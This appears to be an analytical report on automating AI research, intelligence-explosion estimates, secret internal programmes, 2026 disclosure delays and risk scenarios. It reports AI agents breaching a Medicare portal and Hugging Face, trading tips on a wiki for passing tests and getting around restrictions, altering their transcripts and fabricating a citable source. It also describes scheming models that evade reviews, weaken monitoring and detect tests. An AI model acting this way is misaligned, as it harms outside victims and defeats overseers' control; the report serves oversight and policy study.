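If poor research judgement means that agents always waste nine experiments out of ten, effective research effort is a tenth of what it could be. Progress is slower, but λ and β don't change, so a loop that was going to accelerate still will. The damage is greater if good judgement becomes more important as the easy ideas run out. Then R grows more slowly than A, and extra agents mainly add experiments that aren't worth running.

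Agents might also improve only the parts of AI development where success is easy to measure. Cunningham and colleagues show why that could produce a temporary speed-up instead of a lasting acceleration. If half the cost of a system comes from processes that agents can optimise and half from processes they can't, even making the first half free only doubles overall efficiency. Some parts also have limited room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most become twice as fast.

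The evidence so far roughly fits this account. Clark's *Automating AI Research* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup on an Anthropic test that asks a model to speed up the training code for a small language model. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. But when agents had to train a small existing model to do better on a range of tests, the best scored between 25% and 28%, compared with 51% for the versions human researchers had made. Both tasks have a score to aim at, but the second involves more choices about what to try.

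Judgement also shows some signs of improving. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview did better than the human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But making one good decision is easier than running a project for months, which the agents in the Kirgis study did badly. Clark argues that this may matter less than people think, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but thinks it could still improve itself without them, though more slowly. His account of progress seems right for the past few years, but it may be less true of the next few if routine improvements run out first, as assumed in the model.

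### Chips are not really fixed

All of these limits apply to a feedback loop in which AI improves only software. Computing power would keep growing in the meantime. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes this software loop from loops in which AI improves chip technology or expands chip production. A company can also use revenue from better models and new investment to buy more chips, which eases the limits on experiments and training.

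These loops are slower because factories and data centres take time to build. They can also fail for reasons unrelated to research. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. Investors might also decide they have spent enough. So leaving hardware out probably makes an explosion look somewhat less likely than it is, though the omission matters less over a few months than over several years.

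### Whether the loop is strong enough

Eth and Davidson estimate the ratio of λ to β by counting how many times software efficiency has doubled for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. If the ratio is above 1, an automated version of the same process would accelerate. For image recognition, an analysis by Epoch AI gave 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

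They then raised the estimate to between 1 and 4, because the studies left out improvements made after the main training run and gains that let models do new things. Next they lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing fast. From this they estimated a 30 to 60% chance of a software-driven explosion, assuming that AI can fully automate the research, hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes. Both adjustments are educated guesses of roughly a factor of two, and either could move the result across the dividing line. The report dates from March 2025, before most of the automation that companies have since disclosed.

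Tadepalli reaches a similar answer with newer data. His central estimates are 3.45 for the condition on the shrinking share of human tasks and 1.07 for the one on efficiency, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. When he ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, 49% of the runs exploded. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the runs. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth exploded, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

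Tadepalli's 49% estimate leaves out some of the most important obstacles. He counts only the chips that run the agents, not those needed for experiments or training, so the estimate should be lower if compute is a serious limit. He also derives the growth in capability from METR's time horizons, which overstate what agents can do on messier work. I expect his finding about efficiency to hold up longer than the percentage. Published estimates of efficiency differ by a factor of ten, and the companies have better data than anyone else.

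Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already sustaining itself. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch index, their measure of capability. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must make research about twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and its staff reported being four times as productive. Even if the staff's estimate is accurate, that is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" but appear to be strengthening.

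The 15% threshold is uncertain because it assumes that software efficiency triples every year, while the same paper also cites an estimate of tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. A fourfold productivity gain, if real, would clear the lower threshold, but a doubling works out to about 4% per point and would clear neither. Since staff surveys tend to exaggerate, the gain probably fell short over the period as a whole. The average over 16 points is a weaker guide to the latest models, which may have added more per point than earlier ones.

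The three estimates put the loop close to the dividing line, but they rely on much the same studies of how fast AI software has improved. If those studies are wrong, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

### When full automation might arrive

In May 2026 Clark estimated a 60% or greater chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor, with no human involved, by the end of 2028. He did not expect it in 2026, but thought a demonstration with a smaller model might come within a year or two. His case rests largely on how quickly AI has mastered tests of individual research skills. On a test of reproducing the results of published papers, for example, the best score rose from about 21% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

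Those tests supply a clear task and a way to check the answer, so they are better evidence about engineering than about deciding what to research. Clark acknowledges this gap, and his forecast depends on models becoming more creative or on creativity mattering less than it seems. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he sees more than most forecasters do and has an obvious interest in the subject, though he says he relied mainly on public information. He also forecasts who will do the research, but not how much faster progress would be.

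GovAI reports that some experts think full automation could come within the next few years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but a company's target is only weak evidence of when it will succeed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds on the same family of growth models as Eth and Davidson. Tadepalli objects that these models treat research as a single quantity, so that enough mediocre researchers can always replace one brilliant one. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

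Someone can accept these dates and still doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow. According to Eth and Davidson, sceptics often argue that designing and manufacturing better chips is slow, and that this would hold progress back even after AI had taken over the research.

### Why experts could not settle it

At the Georgetown workshop in July 2025, most participants with strong opinions fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while people still had some advantages over AI. Toner and colleagues report that participants often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation works.

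In one scenario, AI takes over a growing share of the research, each gain helps to remove the next obstacle, and productivity rises from 1.2 times the human level to ten times and eventually a thousand. In a second, called the "fizzle", the gains become too small to sustain this growth. In a third, Amdahl's law applies, and the tasks left to people limit the speed of the research as a whole. In the fourth, called the "expanding pie", each round of automation reveals new kinds of work that only people can do. Progress could then be very fast, with humans still central to it.

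More data might not settle this disagreement, because each side can explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. When models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard, someone who expected slow progress could take that as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a sudden improvement once they were fixed. As AI automates more tasks, people who expect fast progress can argue that this speeds up the automation of the rest, and people who expect slow progress can argue that AI is getting through the easy tasks and will soon reach the hard ones.

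The growth model has the same problem. A company with λ just above β and one with λ just below it would look almost identical for the first few doublings, as the table shows, and any real measurement would be noisy. The abilities that matter most, such as setting a research direction, may also show little measurable progress until shortly before full automation. For these reasons, Toner and colleagues conclude that an extreme outcome may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. They still want better data, which is reasonable because early measurements could narrow the range of possible outcomes even if they could not show which one will occur.

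Participants also disagreed about how automated AI research would affect the world outside the companies. An AI system that is excellent at AI research might need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before it was any good at biology or manufacturing. If so, large effects on everyone else would come some time after the lab's rapid progress, and governments could use that time if they knew about it.

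### The range of speed multipliers

The informed people who expect the least acceleration defend multipliers between 1 and 2, because they think human tasks or scarce chips will hold back the whole process. METR's estimate for Anthropic is already at the top of that range, so anyone who still expects little or no acceleration has to argue that the measurement is too high or that the effect is temporary.

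Until recently, most forecasters thought a multiplier of 3 was unlikely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines better software with more computing power, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong prediction record, gave 8%. Cunningham and colleagues cite those figures among the best evidence for acceleration. The forecasts predate nearly all the company data from 2026, and some of the forecasters would probably give higher odds today.

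Eth and Davidson suggest that just after full automation, software efficiency might double every one or two months instead of every six, which is three to six times as fast. They also work through a scenario in which progress is extremely fast at first but then slows. The first year brings about five years of progress, the second brings a year and a half, and the third returns to roughly the old pace.

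Multipliers above 10 require the loop to keep accelerating. GovAI describes compressing years of progress into months or less, and fitting three years into three months would mean a multiplier of 12. Eth and Davidson think that in an explosion software could come to double every few days, which would be at least 30 times today's pace. Nobody has observed anything close to this, and the loop would have to overcome the limits on experiments and training time for many doublings in a row. The workshop's hundredfold and thousandfold figures illustrate one picture of automation and are not measurements.

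The evidence therefore mostly supports a multiplier between 2 and 10. A higher one is a real possibility, but much less certain. The size of the multiplier matters a great deal for disclosure, because the progress a company makes before outsiders hear of it grows with both the multiplier and the length of the delay.

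## How an automated research programme could stay unknown outside the company

Once a developer releases a model, customers report its faults, researchers publish tests, journalists write about it and competitors look for weaknesses. Nearly none of this happens if a company uses a model only for its own research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds that information about internal systems then comes only from what the company chooses to disclose. A fully automated research programme could therefore go unnoticed for some time even if nobody tried to hide it.

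### Signals that depend on a release

Anyone who buys a subscription can test a released model, but independent testers can examine an internal model only if the company gives them access. METR, for example, could examine Anthropic's unreleased models only because Anthropic allowed it to.

Developers also publish less about models they don't release, because they write many of their publications for a launch. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI as admitting that it often saved up findings about unintended model behaviour until it had several, or added them to the system cards of new models. A model that is never released may never get a system card. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised developers' safety policies because most of them concentrated on testing before public release.

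Internal models are also harder to track over time. Customers want a product that behaves the same way from week to week, so public models tend to come in numbered versions. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can keep retraining an internal system and connecting it to others without any natural point to reassess it. An evaluator who examined the system might know little about the version in use two months later.

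Outsiders can learn from hiring and staff talk without waiting for a release, but both are hard to interpret. A company that stops recruiting junior researchers may have automated their jobs, or it may be saving money. Employees know much more, though fewer of them would know about a programme in which AI did most of the work. Agents with internet access may also leave traces that outsiders find, which is how they discovered one of the incidents of 2026, but agents that only write code and run experiments on the company's own chips leave no such traces.

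### The argument for a secret intelligence explosion

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum essay apparently written in 2025, goes further and asks whether a company could deliberately hide such a programme. The author expects AI systems to speed up AI research dramatically within a few years, but the argument about secrecy doesn't depend on that forecast, because it concerns what a company would do if an intelligence explosion began.

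The company would have less reason to release its best models, because they might be worth more doing research internally than being sold as products. It would also have reasons to hide them. Rivals who learned of the acceleration might race harder, and a hostile state might try to steal the model, since a thief with enough chips could quickly catch up. The public might panic, and the government might slow the company down or nationalise it. But a government that saw a military advantage might also want secrecy.

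These motives would lead companies to hide their work from different people. A company afraid of nationalisation would hide its progress from its own government, while one working on a military project would share it with parts of that government and hide it from everyone else. Some of the motives are respectable. METR, which wants much more openness, accepts that keeping a model's existence secret gives the model some protection against theft.

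The most original part of the essay concerns the workforce. The author argues that a large project could stay secret because a small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, whereas people often assume that hundreds of employees would have to know about it. The company could move its junior researchers to other projects to avoid a sudden wave of departures that would attract attention. It could divide the remaining staff into groups that each knew little, and give them AI assistants that released further information only when a task required it. AI systems could also watch every computer in the company for attempts to contact a journalist, and help managers keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive work.

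AI workers would be easier to control than people. For comparison, the author imagines a secret weapons programme in North Korea, whose scientists take regular polygraph tests, can't leave the site and can't speak without someone listening. Such measures are expensive and make people work badly. With software they cost little, because a company can record everything an agent reads and writes, question it as often as it likes and erase its memory. One reviewer of the essay doubted that AI companies would treat their human staff so coldly or reorganise so quickly. The author thought the objection reasonable but didn't see a serious obstacle if senior managers were determined.

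Events in 2026 give a better reason for doubt, because OpenAI's agents turned out to be poor at keeping secrets. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, a group of them made more than 15,000 edits to a public website, some under usernames such as "OpenAIResearcher". A company that wanted secrecy would presumably cut its agents off from the internet, but OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents that later broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models and datasets. The essay's argument holds if agents reliably stay where the company puts them, but if they don't, a larger AI workforce could mean more leaks.

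The author is least sure how a company would pay for the work. The essay puts the cost of an intelligence explosion between $70 million and $2 trillion and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as its main case. Private investors have financed projects of that size. The Channel Tunnel cost about $21 billion in today's money, the Gorgon gas project in Australia cost $54 billion, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. Investors would ask what they were buying, but a company could keep selling weaker models. It could also give a few very profitable customers, such as trading firms, limited access to better models, or compete with them.

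The cost estimate is too wide to support a strong conclusion, and the author admits looking only briefly at the comparisons. The suggestion about weaker models is more convincing because developers already sell one model while working with a newer one internally. A company that extended this gap from a few months to a year would still have revenue, users and regular product announcements.

An employee could try to raise the alarm, but the author asks what they could post online that would convince anyone. People would probably dismiss a claim that the company's AI was massively speeding up research, since AI companies often make such claims. A report of actual harm might be more convincing. Commenters on the essay suggested that the employee would need documents, such as logs of the AI system working on its own or extensive internal correspondence, and this made the author somewhat more optimistic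 about whistleblowers. Confidentiality agreements and loyalty to colleagues might still keep people silent, and much would depend on what protection they had.

Overall, the essay judges a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". That seems about right for a programme that a company hides completely for years. It may understate the likelihood that the public hears about a programme six months late, because such a delay requires none of the surveillance or deception the essay describes.

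### Why complete secrecy would probably fail

The most practical obstacle to secrecy is that frontier developers need very large amounts of new capital, which is easier to raise with a successful product and growing sales. A company that held back its best model would also risk losing customers to a rival that released one just as good. One reader of the essay added that cheap, slightly older models can already do much of what expensive ones do, which limits what anyone could earn from a secret lead. The same reader thought that the evidence so far was against secrecy, and that governments would know which companies to watch if only one or two could start an intelligence explosion.

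A model that does AI research can learn from whether its experiments work, which doesn't require customers. If models learn a great deal from conversations with customers, a developer that withdrew its newest model from the market would lose some training material, but this objection to secrecy was stronger when most models were chatbots.

Data centres are too big to hide. In the essay's satellite image of one, a football field is a small rectangle in a corner. An image shows a building's size and perhaps its power use, but not what its chips are doing. According to the essay, a data centre serving a chatbot looks the same as one running research agents. In principle, someone could add up a company's chips, subtract those its customers need and notice that too many were left over. But they would need figures for how much computing each model uses, and a company could make those figures misleading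 by serving customers with small, efficient models. Most of the construction would also happen before the acceleration began, when another large data centre would not seem unusual.

Foreign intelligence services might find out about the project anyway, which would reduce a government's reasons to keep it secret. But that wouldn't help the public much, because a rival state that had penetrated the company would have no reason to announce what it knew. That state could end up better informed than the voters and most of the legislators in the company's own country. Investors could also know about the project without the public finding out, because a company can brief them under a confidentiality agreement.

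The public is therefore most likely to learn of the programme through a leak. Leaks become more likely as more people know the secret and as it becomes more important. All of these obstacles make it difficult to keep the programme secret forever, but they do less to prevent secrecy for several months. If progress is fastest just after full automation, as in Eth and Davidson's scenario, most of the change could happen during even a short period of secrecy.

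### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

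A stricter count in the same paper gives a less lopsided result. Of the 20 people who clearly addressed whether companies would release models able to do AI research, ten expected the models to stay internal, four expected a public release and six gave mixed answers. Some of the 17 may have meant that a company would keep its full model and sell a weaker one. One doctoral student described how a company might train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach the smaller, cheaper models that customers get.

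Competition was the most common reason interviewees gave for expecting secrecy, and came up in 12 interviews. A company that sold an automated researcher would give its rivals a tool for catching up. Ten people mentioned scarce computing power, because chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. A former employee of a frontier developer suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would take $1 million in salaries, in which case selling access to the public would be a poor use of the chips. Six people worried that others might copy or misuse the model.

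Ten people mentioned the need for revenue and investment as a reason a company would not keep such a model to itself. A startup founder thought that researchers preoccupied with superintelligence forget that their employers have to raise another $20 billion every year. Seven people expected governments to step in, and one predicted that the FBI would raid a company that kept the model secret. Three doubted that any company could keep the knowledge inside for long, because researchers change jobs so often.

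The sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. Ten of the participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. One person identified the themes in the interviews, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the answers into categories such as "expects internal". The reasons people gave are therefore more useful than the percentages. "Internal" generally meant withheld from the public and customers, but not necessarily from governments.

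By late 2026 the prediction had come partly true. Developers were using stronger models than the public had seen, but they had not kept AI coding ability to themselves, and were selling agents that their own researchers used every day. Two interviewees had suggested that a company's decision to keep its best models internal would itself be a sign of rapid acceleration, but outsiders would need some way of observing that decision for the sign to be useful.

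### Disclosure delays in 2026

Nobody can measure how long it would take to discover a secret automated research programme, because there may not be one. A series of incidents in 2026 gives some idea of how quickly news of unexpected events gets out of AI companies. In each, AI agents did something outside the company that their developer had not intended.

| Incident | Event | Company knew | Notice to those affected or to a government | Public learned |
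|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | Suspicious activity found 19 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | Attack, 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July |
| OpenAI: German-language wiki | May to June | Undisclosed; possibly June | European Commission, undisclosed date | 4 September |
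| Anthropic: tests that reached three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July |
| OpenAI: file uploaded during a test | October 2025 | Probably 25 May | – | 16 September |

The Medicare case is the best documented, because an Australian minister later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the event. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours.

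The government caused part of the remaining delay. Services Australia took until 15 September to confirm the weakness, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute became involved only that weekend, after a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had told it. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). By then his government had known for nearly two weeks, though it had spent some of that time checking and fixing the problem.

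News of the Hugging Face intrusion became public fastest, mainly because the victim noticed. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI wrote in a later technical report that it detected suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face on 20 July. It made its role public the next day. OpenAI has cited this prompt announcement as an example of its normal response to a security incident, while Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* measures the delay from the intrusion rather than from OpenAI's discovery of it. Both accounts are roughly accurate.

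Even then, the details came out in stages. Fortune (2026) noted on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI did not publish the full chronology until its technical report in August.

In the German case, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a little-visited site for programmers, as a message board in May to exchange advice on passing tests and getting around restrictions. By June, a moderator was deleting their pages. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have connected the edits with the company until late August, when two independent researchers found them while searching for signs of stray AI agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, covered their findings on 4 September, the day Reuters broke the story. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. The European Commission later said it had received a report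 from OpenAI but wouldn't say when, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*.

Other companies besides OpenAI have disclosed incidents late. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened. OpenAI appears most often in the table partly because journalists, researchers and the Australian parliament have established so many of its dates.

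The last row comes from six cases that OpenAI published on 16 September alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The Indian Express describes a model that uploaded a file to the internet in October 2025 so it could cite the file as a source. This appears to be the same case that Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists as discovered on 25 May 2026. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to notice it and nearly four more to publish it. OpenAI published the most recently discovered of the six cases 38 days after finding it on 9 August.

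### Three causes of delay

A company can disclose an event late because it did not know about it, was still investigating it, or knew about it and withheld the information. These reasons look much the same from outside, and more than one can apply to a single incident.

OpenAI seems not to have known for up to 54 days that its agent had entered the Medicare portal. The company already had the relevant records, but nobody had looked at them. It found the incident only after the Hugging Face attack led it to review "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Without that attack, the incident might have remained undiscovered for much longer.

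When a company says it did not know about something, some of its employees may sometimes have seen signs that others would have understood. In late May, before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI team noticed agents using an internal system in unexpected ways. Security staff investigated alerts about related activity on 27 June and 5 July. The on-call staff in June advised that the test didn't need to stop, and in July the incident managers did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages to each other. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. A company with more agents and fewer researchers could easily miss more such signals.

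Investigation explains some of the later delays. A company that announces every alarm will often be wrong, and describing a security weakness before it is fixed may help attackers. In the Hugging Face case, investigation took a day or two. In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at least 29 days after it recorded the incident, and the public evidence doesn't show how much work it did in that time. According to news reports quoted in the Australian emails, OpenAI aimed under its September framework to publish within six business days if a case was ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needed a minor investigation. A private warning to an affected government should usually take less time than a public report.

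The German wiki incident is the clearest example of a company not disclosing what it knew. OpenAI learned of it weeks before the Reuters story but kept it quiet while executives dealt with the consequences of the Hugging Face breach, according to Reuters reporting in The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them not to talk. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff or discouraged an investigation. OpenAI said in a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had considered the case similar to unintended behaviour it had already described in research publications.

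It is disputed when OpenAI first knew. *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the researchers suspect June, because computers with OpenAI addresses visited the wiki then and the agents' posts fell sharply afterwards. This is suggestive, but an employee can visit a website without the company's leaders hearing about it, and the moderator's deletions could also explain the drop in posts. OpenAI's statement gives no date. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer.

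A company can keep information from the public without planning to. OpenAI had one procedure for security breaches and a slower one for research findings, and it treated the wiki incident as a research finding. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that OpenAI had no common standard to follow, and that even the European code of practice it had signed didn't clearly set a deadline for this kind of event. A company could treat the automation of its research in the same way, as an interesting technical result to publish when someone has time to write the paper.

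The incidents are an imperfect guide to how long news of an automated research programme would take to get out. Each involved contact with the outside world, and in two of them outsiders noticed before the company announced anything. Successful research has no victim who might check the logs, so it could stay unknown for longer. But companies have more reason to publicise progress than accidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on automation without a scandal forcing them to.

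### Gaps between internal use and release

A closer comparison is the time between a company's first use of a model and the public's first chance to see it. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4 in 2023. AISI estimates a similar gap of several months for today's strongest models. The public learned of the three unreleased Anthropic models in METR's assessment about one to four months after their training finished, though METR knew sooner.

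Some models never reach the public. Outsiders learned about one OpenAI model only because it had helped break into another company, Hugging Face. When OpenAI (2026) first explained the incident, it referred to an unnamed "pre-release" model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, its best public model at the time. A week later, it clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. According to CyberScoop, only a small number of staff had used it. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, which are useful qualities in an automated researcher.

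If internal progress speeds up while the gap between releases stays the same, each new public model will be a bigger improvement on the last. Progress would look fairly smooth inside the company but come in sudden jumps outside it, as the secrecy essay's author said in reply to a reader. An outsider could in principle notice the larger jumps, but only after the work that produced them had finished.

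A company may use a long gap before release for safety tests, so the gap is not necessarily bad. Releasing models sooner would shorten the public's wait but leave less time for testing. A company can avoid that trade-off by disclosing that an internal model exists, and roughly what it can do, before deciding whether to release it. METR similarly argued in 2025 that developers should disclose dangerous capabilities and their plans for managing them, even for models that are not public, without having to reveal everything about how those models work.

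## What could go wrong, and whether it justifies public oversight

A company could automate its AI research in secret for a year without causing harm, unless something else went wrong in that time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of the AI systems doing the research, or how someone could use those systems to gather power unnoticed. The paper was written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. GovAI's September 2026 paper adds the dangers of new capabilities arriving too quickly and of conflict between states. Each of these four routes to harm requires several events to happen in a row, and some of those events are much less likely than others.

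### A flawed model shapes its successors

A model can pass a fault to its successor by accident. Suppose an agent builds practice tasks for the next model, and some of the coding tasks can be passed with code that recognises the test instead of solving the problem. The next model learns this trick in training. The company then has that model build and grade tasks for its own successor, which learns the trick too. To cause lasting harm, the fault has to enter the training material, carry over into the next model, escape the company's tests and remain until the company depends too heavily on the model to replace it.

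Stix and colleagues worry more about scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In their example, a company gives a model the broad mission of improving AI research. The model cuts training costs by two thirds, so the developers give it more computing power and more freedom. Ethics reviews and legal checks then slow the work down, and the model gets better results when it finds ways around them. Because training rewards results, it also rewards this evasion, until the model routinely hides what it does. By then it has access to the code that trains and monitors its successors, and it could weaken the monitoring or sabotage safety research that might expose it. A person could do something similar, and Stix and colleagues give the example of an employee who tampers with training data to produce a line of models loyal to that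 employee.

Some evidence supports the early steps. GovAI reports that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. It also reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to alter their own transcripts. But the scheming researchers had seen by 2025 took place in controlled tests, and Stix and colleagues describe it as incompetent.

Those tests may also miss some bad behaviour, because a model may behave somewhat better when it recognises that it is being tested. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 1% of transcripts, the model said it was probably being tested, but tools that read its internal activity suggested that it recognised the test in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed that recognition, bad behaviour increased modestly.

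The weakest step in this scenario is a scheming model passing its goals to its successor. Companies change their training data between models, and they can compare a new model with an older one or go back to the older one. Nobody knows how to give a model particular goals reliably, so a scheming model that tried to pass on its own might produce a successor with quite different ones. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successor with unpredictable goals could also be dangerous. Problems can also pass from one model to the next by accident, which requires no such skill, and ordinary software bugs can go unfixed for years. Accidental transmission is probably more likely than deliberate transmission, though usually less harmful.

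### A company or faction gains a decisive lead

One risk is that progress speeds up inside a company, and the small group that controls access to the best model turns that model's abilities into money, influence or force before rivals, courts and governments can respond. GovAI points out that the usual checks on power work only while nobody can think and act far more effectively than everyone else.

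The early steps are fairly plausible, since outsiders might see little of such a programme. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to the next model and gradually start using it for their own ends. Such a plot would normally need many people, any of whom might keep incriminating documents or refuse to help, but AI systems could replace most of them.

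A much smaller case shows how one person can bias a model that many others use. Stix and colleagues cite a report that xAI's Grok 3 model at one point had standing instructions to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemed to confirm the report.

Turning such abilities into power that nobody could take back would be much harder, and this is the step most likely to fail. A company's chips sit in buildings that police can enter, and many of them run on electricity from outside suppliers. A court can freeze its bank accounts. Even excellent AI advice would not give the company soldiers, and new technologies still need experiments and supply chains, which take time. Competitors might also catch up. GovAI cites an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months, although such comparisons generally leave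 out models that companies keep to themselves. A four-month gap also matters more when progress is fast, since at 12 times the ordinary rate it would amount to four years of ordinary progress.

A faction would be more likely to succeed with support from part of a state. Anyone who seizes power normally needs many officials and soldiers to cooperate, and GovAI warns that automating important state functions would reduce the number needed. Stix and colleagues also describe a slower process, in which governments come to depend on one company's AI for critical strategic work and the company gains power without seizing it. This seems more likely than a coup, partly because nobody has to intend it.

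### Dangerous capabilities arrive before defences

An internal model might become very good at hacking or biology while the people who would have to defend against those abilities knew nothing about it. If someone outside the company then got hold of the model, they could do a lot of damage before the defenders caught up.

The first step has better evidence than most because researchers have measured the relevant abilities. In December 2025, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The models were also more helpful than PhD-level experts when an experiment had gone wrong. The length of hacking tasks that AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. A company can produce such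 a model without trying, because dangerous abilities often come with useful ones. Lermen's example is Mythos, which is strong at both cyberattack and cyberdefence.

Internal models would be especially valuable to a thief because some are versions that never refuse a request, which Stix and colleagues call "helpful-only". Even without a theft, harm could come from the agents attacking outside systems, or from a less careful company reaching the same capability a few months later.

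For cyberattacks, the least likely step is getting access to the model, since an outside attacker cannot use one that is well guarded. Willing attackers certainly exist. The Straits Times reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. For biological weapons, the least likely step comes after access, because someone with the model would still need materials, laboratory skills and the wish to cause an outbreak, and good advice does not guarantee a working pathogen.

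But defence against a pathogen is much slower. GovAI points out that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. In computer security, AI can help attackers and defenders at similar speed, though organisations still take time to install patches. An early warning would therefore be very useful, if it reached people who could act on it.

### A rival state suspects the lead

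A secret programme could cause an international crisis even if it never produced an intelligence explosion. GovAI warns that the prospect of a decisive lead could alone provoke conflict. If an intelligence service noticed that an American company had stopped releasing its best models, it could not tell whether the company had made a breakthrough, run into safety problems or run short of chips. A nervous government might assume it was a breakthrough.

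That government would escalate only if it believed that the lead would soon become decisive, that waiting was more dangerous than acting, and that an attack would work. The decision to attack is the least likely step in this scenario, because an attack risks a war now to prevent an uncertain disadvantage later, and destroying one data centre might only delay the programme. Stealing the model is less risky and would help the rival catch up. Theft and cyber sabotage are therefore much more likely than a military strike, although either could lead to further retaliation.

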